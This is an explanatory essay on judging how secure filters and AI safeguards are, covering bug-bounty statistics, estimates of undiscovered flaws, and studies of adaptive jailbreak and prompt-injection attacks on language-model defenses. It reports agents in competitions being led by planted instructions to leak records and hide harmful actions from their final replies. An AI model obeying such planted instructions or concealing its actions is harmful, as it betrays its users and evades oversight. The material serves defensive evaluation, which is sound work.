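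People often say that a few specialists find most flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) checked this in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, using rewards from 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne. Among the more productive hunters, the share with more than x finds in a program fell roughly as 1 ÷ x^1.63, so doubling x cut the share to about a third. If all hunters followed that curve, the most productive fifth would make about 54% of the finds and the top 1% about 17%.

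That is uneven, but a few people are far from finding nearly everything. Maillart and colleagues conclude that no single hunter can find most of the flaws in a program. They also found that a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Their explanation is that each person brings a different mix of skills and soon runs out of flaws that suit it. An organizer who invites only the ten best-known hunters may therefore miss flaws that a larger, less distinguished crowd would find.

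Filter bypasses may be more concentrated than this. Two teams submitted ten of the winning reports in Vercel's firewall bounty, perhaps because different skills matter less when there is only one known attack and one filter. The HackerOne data cover ordinary software flaws and are ten years old. They also come from rewards, so they leave out the people who searched and found nothing, whom we need to count when applying the rule of three.

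The same data give a reason for caution when a bounty goes a long time without reports. The rate of finds fell over time roughly as 1 ÷ t^0.4, so after a year it would be about a fifth of its first-week level. Some of the decline came from flaws getting harder to find, but hunters also moved to other programs. Each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing one. If a bounty receives no reports in its second year, the filter may have improved, or hunters may have stopped testing it.

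When nobody reports a bypass, organizers often can't tell whether the filter is strong or few people tried to break it, because people who find nothing don't report it. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest planting a flaw on purpose and paying for it like a real one. The organizer of a firewall bounty could remove one rule from a test copy and see how long it takes someone to report the gap. If nobody does within a month, the lack of other reports is almost no evidence that the firewall is secure. If several people report it within days, the organizer knows that people were looking. The planted gap has to be about as hard to find as a real bypass, though, since an easy one shows only that people took part.

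### Estimating what remains undiscovered

When a bounty does produce findings, duplicate reports help organizers judge how much is left to find. If nearly every new report repeats an old one, this crowd has probably found most of what it is going to find, but a lot remains if nearly every report is new. Organizers still tend to see duplicates as a nuisance, and *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) lists them among the inefficiencies of bounty programs.

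The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If n is the number of findings, counting duplicates, and f₁ is the number of weaknesses that appear exactly once, then

chance that the next finding is a new weakness ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Suppose a bounty brings in 40 valid reports describing 12 weaknesses. Hunters report one weakness 11 times and three others 8, 6 and 5 times. They report two weaknesses twice each and the remaining six only once. The estimate is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

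This works because a report picked at random from the 40 has a 6 in 40 chance of describing a weakness that none of the other 39 mentions. The next report to arrive should describe a new weakness about as often.

Marcel Böhme brought this method to software security, along with others that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited sample of animals. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each kind of program behavior as a species and each test input as an animal caught. One of the ecologists' formulas estimates the total number of species, using f₂ for the number seen exactly twice:

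total ≈ number found + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

In the bounty example, this gives 12 + 36 ÷ 4 = 21 weaknesses, so nine are still undiscovered. Together they account for only 15% of what this crowd would find next, which means that each is rare. A related formula in Böhme (2018), *Assurance in Software Testing*, predicts how much further testing would help. After another 40 reports, the 15% should fall to about

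15% × (360 ÷ 366)⁴¹ ≈ 7.6%

An organizer can compare that improvement with the cost of 40 more reports.

#### When there are no bypasses to count

If nobody finds a bypass, there are no duplicates to count, so Böhme counts other program behavior instead. A fuzzer, a program that bombards software with automatically generated inputs, might send a million inputs and trigger 50 kinds of behavior exactly once each. The chance that the next input produces something new is then about 50 in a million. An input that exposes a security flaw would count as new behavior, so the estimated chance that the next input exposes one is no higher than that.

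Someone testing a filter could similarly record which rules each attack triggers or which part of the system stops it. If new attacks keep producing new combinations, the tester has more to learn, even if the filter has blocked every attack.

The estimate can be too high or too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that it is cautious, because some weaknesses that appear only once are common ones that happened not to recur. They simulated 20 equally common defects and compared the estimate with the true value.

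| Reports | Average estimate | Average true chance | How often the estimate was at least as high as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

The estimate was slightly too high on average, but with 25 reports it was too low in 47% of the simulations. The paper's title calls it an upper bound, which is true only on average. A company has only one set of reports, so it needs to add a margin to the estimate.

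If the company keeps checking the estimate and stops testing when it likes the result, a chance dip in the estimate will look like success. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks the estimate. On records of AI coding agents, it was tighter than a Good-Turing limit with a simple correction for repeated checking.

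#### What an adversary changes

All these estimates assume that the next finding comes from the same source as the earlier ones. In the basic version of Li and colleagues' method, each test is an independent draw from the tasks that users will bring after release. They extend it to cases where the test tasks differ from real use in a known way, but nobody knows in advance what mix of attacks an adversary will send.

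Suppose the company in the invented bounty repairs all 12 known weaknesses. If hunters kept choosing attacks as before, 85% of the attacks that used to work would now fail. But a hunter whose favorite attack stops working will look for another. An adversary can spend weeks looking for one of the nine remaining weaknesses, and needs to find it only once. A weakness's rarity in the reports shows that this crowd seldom found it, perhaps because nobody had a reason to look there.

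Böhme limits the estimate to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and no more efficient a fuzzer, and to flaws that the tester could have produced and would have recognized. Böhme gives the example of a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't imitate a low battery will never find it.

The estimates can still work when the tester adapts to feedback. Böhme tested them with AFL, a fuzzer that uses the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. Over a total of 8.2 months of running time on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more testing. But they used data from a fuzzer to predict that same fuzzer's future behavior, and an adversary with a better idea is more like a different fuzzer.

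Bounty rules can also distort the data. Vercel repaired its firewall as reports came in, so later hunters couldn't report the same bypass. If each technique appeared only once for that reason, f₁ would equal n and the estimate would be 100%, however few bypasses remained. Paying only the first finder has a similar effect, because people who suspect that someone else has already reported a bypass may not report it themselves.

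### The price of a bypass

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security in money by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers had long judged codes by what it would cost to break them with the best available tools.

A reward can put both an upper and a lower bound on the cost of breaking a filter. If a company pays $5,000 for a bypass, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost was at most $5,000. If the company offers $5,000 for every new bypass and repairs each one until the reports stop, the cost should now be at least $5,000, because anyone who could find a bypass for less would have done so and kept the difference.

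By this logic, bypassing Vercel's firewall cost at most $50,000 when the company was paying that much per technique. Bypassing the 2011 ModSecurity rules cost at most the value of the prize, a T-shirt, although the winners were presumably also competing for fun and reputation.

Bounties can also help compare products. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) imagines a company whose $250 reward goes unclaimed while it buys a flaw in a competitor's product for $100. The company can then argue that its product is more secure. This seems fairer than counting reported flaws, which makes a product look worse when more people examine it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) calls a bounty an "economic guarantee of security" because the vendor shows how much it would pay for a flaw that nobody has reported.

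The lower limit holds only if the offer is open to anyone, applies to every new flaw and stays open after each repair. An offer that pays only the first winner, like OpenAI's main prizes, ends when somebody wins, so the lack of claims after that proves nothing. Schechter also suggested starting with a low reward and raising it until someone claims it, which would show roughly what a flaw costs without overpaying.

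#### Why a reward may go unclaimed

A prize may go unclaimed even when it is much larger than the cost of finding a bypass, because experts risk doing the work and losing to someone else. Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak and values that time at $10,000. A $25,000 prize would be worth the effort if the expert were sure of winning it. But if four equally good experts compete and only the first gets paid, each has a one in four chance of winning, worth $6,250 on average, and may sensibly decide not to start.

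Gersbach and colleagues show that a bigger crowd doesn't solve this. In their model, each additional searcher lowers everyone else's chance of the prize, so the number who take part levels off no matter how many people could. In one example, a flaw exists with 50% probability, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it if it does, and the budget is five times the lowest cost of searching. If the whole budget goes on the real flaw, their formulas give an average of 0.93 searchers and a 37% chance that anyone finds the flaw if it exists. Spending part of the budget on an easy planted flaw draws in more searchers and can raise that chance to 60%.

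Some people never consider the offer, perhaps because they haven't heard of it or have heard that the company treats hunters badly. Akgul and colleagues report that hunters are unsure what a finding will earn and are often disappointed by how programs respond. Ozment notes that hunters have to spend time learning how a product works, whether or not they find anything.

Non-disclosure agreements make a reward less valuable to researchers. Ozment recommends giving successful hunters public credit as well as money, because many want a reputation. A researcher who signs OpenAI's agreement gives up the chance to publish their work, so $25,000 may be worth less to them than a smaller prize that lets them publish.

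When an invitation-only program finds no bypass, it shows only that the people it admitted didn't find one. Participants in the bounty for Anthropic's third classifier system found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program found several. The cost to break a filter depends on who can do it most cheaply, and that person may not have applied or may have been turned away.

A hunter may also earn more elsewhere, for example by using a secret firewall bypass to claim bounties from many websites. Böhme reports that two brokers' prices for a complete set of phone exploits had been stable at $2.5 million to $3 million since 2019, and that another broker had offered $20 million. With buyers offering that much, an unclaimed $100,000 reward would be very weak evidence that no exploit exists. There is no comparable public price for getting past an AI classifier.

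Schechter answers that black-market sellers have to worry about resale. Anyone who buys a flaw for less than the reward can resell it to the vendor at a profit, so cheap flaws should reach the vendor eventually. Ozment accepts this but notes that flaws worth more than the reward won't reach the vendor, and that a hunter can report a flaw to the vendor and then sell it to criminals to use until the repair is ready.

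Even a sound lower limit on the cost of breaking a system must be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Schechter's example is a system that costs at least $1,000 to break and protects $100, which is safe unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Attackers can often do that with filters, because one bypass may work on thousands of websites. Ozment concedes that the total value behind a widely used product will almost certainly exceed any reward, but notes that criminals still have to turn access into money, which is difficult and risky. Someone who wants a chemical weapon doesn't face that obstacle and needs only enough money and skill to find a jailbreak. An unclaimed $25,000 prize is weak evidence that a filter would stop a group that can spend ten times as much.

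## Do fixed tests predict what an adaptive attacker will achieve?

A filter that blocks any message containing one of 1,000 phrases from published jailbreaks would block every message in a test built from those phrases, but none from an attacker who had read the list and avoided the phrases on it. Real filters recognize more than exact phrases, but their developers often use known attacks to build and tune them, and then report how many known attacks they stop.

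Machine learning researchers had this problem with image recognition. A small change to a picture can make a model misidentify it, and many published defenses seemed to prevent this. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had accepted. Seven worked largely by interfering with a calculation that standard attacks depend on. The three researchers adjusted the attacks to allow for this and broke six of those defenses completely and the seventh partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 newer defenses. Their developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but those attacks were too weak.

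### Twelve defenses for language models

Carlini and Tramèr later joined Nasr and colleagues in testing 12 published defenses for language models. The team released its results in October 2025 and presented them at USENIX Security 2026. They think these defenses are tested less well than image defenses were a decade ago. A standard algorithm that takes little compute breaks most weak image defenses, so any developer can run a serious attack. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often do better, so developers tend to test against lists of old jailbreaks instead.

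Some of the 12 defenses guard against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email or web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed. They mostly used programs that improved each attempt based on the result of the last.

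Adaptive attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to ignore planted instructions, is typical. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and more than 95% of the time against each of three defenses that add protective instructions to the model's prompt.

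Four of the 12 were filters: Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor, PIGuard, and a detector from Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, such as managing a calendar or booking travel. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded with each filter in front of two models. The fixed attack is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo.

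| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

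On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter. A developer who tested any of these filters on that model with the fixed attack would get a perfect score and might wrongly credit the filter. The adaptive attack succeeded between 49% and 81% of the time.

The fixed attack was more informative on Gemini. It greatly underestimated the adaptive success rates, but it ranked the defenses in roughly the right order, with PIGuard the hardest to get past and the unfiltered model the easiest. PIGuard also did best in both kinds of test on the study's two other models. A fixed test may therefore be a fair guide to which filter is stronger, if some of its attacks still work, but a poor guide to how strong any filter is.

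PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant filters would keep their advantage if someone tuned them to a false positive rate that users would accept.

The filters did make attacks harder. When the search program succeeded against Gemini, it needed a median of 13 queries without a filter and 46 with PIGuard, which is still very few for a program. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but that stacking several of them doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

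PIGuard, PromptGuard and the Protect AI detector are small classifiers trained partly on known attacks. The study didn't include the much more elaborate systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use for biology and cybersecurity, so its percentages don't apply to them. Several of the study's researchers work at those two companies.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who attacked 10 models and five of the defenses. First prize was $8,000, and the next six places earned between $250 and $3,500. Whoever found the shortest successful attack on a challenge won another $200. The organizers hid the names of the models and didn't tell participants that a defense might be present.

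The contest and the search program both covered 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on each of them, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people because it pools everyone who tried but counts only a single run of the program. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the program beat the other two.

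In the contest, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, different people attempted the two challenges, or people had learned from one before trying the other. The success rate per attempt in an open contest depends heavily on who takes part, so it is a weak basis for comparing defenses.

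### Did the attackers have too much help?

A defender could object that these attackers had advantages that real ones lack. The search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service would normally hide. Someone who plants instructions in an email often can't see how the agent reacted, let alone try again 50 times.

The search program often defeated MELON, a defense that runs the agent twice and compares its actions, even without information about how MELON worked. It succeeded 76% of the time without that information and 95% of the time with it. Participants in the human contest, who saw no confidence scores, also found 123 successful injections against filters under the strictest conditions.

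The complaint about the number of attempts seems weaker for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before a success never exceeded 110, and anyone with a chatbot account could send that many in a day or two. For prompt injection, each attempt on a real victim might require another suspicious email. But an attacker who can buy the same agent or download the same filter can practice in private and send only the attack that works.

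Two of the 12 defenses, Meta SecAlign and PromptGuard, came from Meta. Some of their developers later co-wrote *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a large public competition. The paper cites Nasr and colleagues and accepts that adaptive attacks easily get past defenses that had reported attack success rates of zero. It raises the objection about access against its own results instead. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, so the paper calls its success rates an upper bound.

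That seems only partly right. Seeing the conversation raises the success rate, but the average also includes beginners and experiments that participants expected to fail. A skilled attacker could exceed that average even with less information.

### Large public competitions

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is part of a series on Gray Swan's Arena, a website where people attack AI models for prizes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI companies sponsor the events. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in the series, which was the largest public one of its kind at the time.

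| Competition | Held | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Models | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | More than 62,000 | 22 | $171,800 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 13 | $40,000 |

In the 2025 challenge, participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by revealing someone else's medical records. They succeeded against every model on every type of forbidden behavior. Instructions planted in material the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

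The later competition covered only planted instructions. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants again succeeded against every model, but success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

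Meta SecAlign was one of the 13 models in the competition, so attacks on it succeeded at most 8.5% of the time there. Nasr and colleagues reported a 96% success rate against the same model. The two figures are compatible because the 96% is the share of tasks on which an attacking program eventually succeeded, whereas the competition's figures are shares of individual attempts, including the failed ones that led up to a success.

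#### Attacks that work on several models

After each competition, the organizers replayed successful attacks against other models. This turned the work of adaptive attackers into a fixed test, as the Core Rule Set developers did with their bounty reports.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that many attacks from the first competition still worked when a set of 4,700 was replayed against 19 models. Most of the models broke their rules on nearly every type of behavior within 10 to 100 attempts. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition.

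Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks from the second competition and found that an attack's success on another model depended on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 of these that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model could therefore block every attack in a test made of attacks on weak models and still be vulnerable to others.

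The replay ranked the models in nearly the same order as the competition had, much as the fixed attack on AgentDojo roughly ranked the filters. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had clearly been the easiest to beat in the competition. The replayed attacks worked on it 45% of the time, less often than on two other models.

Replays also tend to flatter new models. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, failed against only 16% of the attacks. Nobody had yet designed an attack for it, while the set included attacks that participants had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers took at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so those could make up at most

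(9 × 41) ÷ 2,679 ≈ 14%

of the set. Even if every one of them worked on the older model, they would explain less than half of the 29-point gap. Gemini 3 Pro is probably harder to attack, then, though by less than the replay suggests.

#### The 2026 editions

The competition now runs regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists editions in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a new three-week public bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other AI developers, for prompt injections against agents already on sale. These agents will have their built-in protections in place, which should address part of the objection about realism.

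AI companies now also include adaptive tests in their own reports. Anthropic's June 2026 system card has a section on adaptive attackers and another on a live bounty.

The newest models still show the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four kinds of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests and had three other models vote on whether each apparent success was real. Disguises chosen in advance almost always failed. Most of the successful attacks were ones that a program had revised repeatedly in response to the model's answers.

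### How long an expert needs

UK AISI has tested the safeguards of leading AI models by measuring how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The newer model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

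Each figure comes from one successful search, so luck could have played a part. Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak and an expert is equally likely to succeed in any given minute. The chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is

2 ÷ (1 + r)

For r = 42 (seven hours divided by 10 minutes), the formula gives about 4.7%. The improvement is therefore probably real, especially since the public weakness no longer worked. But for r = 2 it gives 67%, so a difference of a few hours between two models is almost no evidence of a real improvement.

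The time also depends on what the expert asks for and whose model it is. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said a jailbreak might take 30 minutes for one company's latest model and five hours for another's. UK AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its safeguards, and found almost no link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

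The 2026 results concern cybersecurity, where safeguards must allow much legitimate work that resembles an attack. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration mistake in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final ones worked. Before GPT-5.6 launched in July, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cited OpenAI's system card.

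The seven-hour result was for biology and the 2026 figures are for hacking, so we can't conclude from them that progress stopped then. Nobody has published a series in which the same experts attack successive models on the same subject with the same access.

#### What the time adds to a block rate

A block rate counts all misses equally. Two filters could each stop 99% of a list of attacks, even if one misses a jailbreak that anyone can copy from the internet and the other misses only attacks that took an expert a week to invent. The second filter would have a longer time-to-break.

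The search time can also be compared with the time a company needs to notice and stop an attack, as with the 2011 time-to-hack figures for ModSecurity. A company has a real chance of doing so during a seven-hour search, but hardly any during a 10-minute one.

In its newest comparison, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. The share that gets past the model's own training, before counting the classifiers around it, has fallen by almost four-fifths. This is a large improvement, but refusal rates don't measure how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak, which might have gone from a few hours to a day or a month.

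However, the hours cover only finding the jailbreak. Reusing it or sending it to someone else takes seconds. The older model in UK AISI's comparison took only 10 minutes to jailbreak because other people had already found and published a way to do it. If someone published a jailbreak for the newer model, breaking it would also take minutes instead of seven hours, until the company fixed the weakness.

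The testers are also unusual attackers. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. For one series of biology tests, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. An outsider with the same skills but without this help would presumably need more time.

### How real attacks differ from tests

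Companies can take measures against real attackers that they usually don't take against testers. OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that reach certain levels of risk, according to its system card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also says it has trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as high-risk. An attacker who searches at length for a bypass sends many suspicious requests, so these measures should make the search harder.

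It is unknown how much harder bans make an attack, because none of the tests in this section measured their effect on a determined attacker, who might open new accounts or spread the work over several. OpenAI switched off some of its enforcement for UK AISI so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. This is sensible if the aim is to find weaknesses, but it means that the testers' hours don't include the delay that bans would cause.

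Companies also look for successful attacks after the fact. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Such a review provides evidence about real attackers, which no contest can, but the finding is the company's own statement. The review also leaves out any attack that nobody recognized, as does Vercel's estimate from its second layer of defense.

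The evidence on fast repair is better. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the weakness and tests again. It also replays old jailbreaks against new models to check that they still fail, and fixed tests are well suited to this. But UK AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 from round to round and expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Repairs therefore shorten the useful life of a jailbreak but don't necessarily make the next one much harder to find. They also depend on someone reporting the jailbreak, which criminals have good reason not to do.

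That secrecy gives real attackers an advantage, because they can keep using a jailbreak that a bounty hunter would have to disclose to get paid. Nobody knows how many secret jailbreaks exist for any model, and there is no obvious way to count them directly.

Real attackers also have no deadline. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. More time doesn't always help, though. The search program that Nasr and colleagues used could make 800 queries per task but usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200. An attacker with a single method may get stuck sooner than a crowd that has many methods and keeps finding more.

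When attackers share their methods, all of them can use the best attacker's work. The most widely applicable attack in the Arena worked, with minor changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 versions of it came from one participant. If that person had posted it online, people with no skill could have used it.

Automation has already made the search for firewall bypasses much more efficient. In *RAT*, Amouei, Rezvani and Fateh (2023) tested a program that learned from each response. Within 30,000 requests, it found about 95% of the known SQL injection bypasses for ModSecurity and all of those for another firewall, NAXSI. Random testing failed because the bypasses were so rare.

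Automated search now works against well-defended AI models as well as weakly defended ones. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and the search continues now that the model is in use. Few attackers could pay for that much computing. But UK AISI's experts still found jailbreaks that OpenAI had to fix before the launch, so an attacker may not need to match OpenAI's spending to find one it missed.
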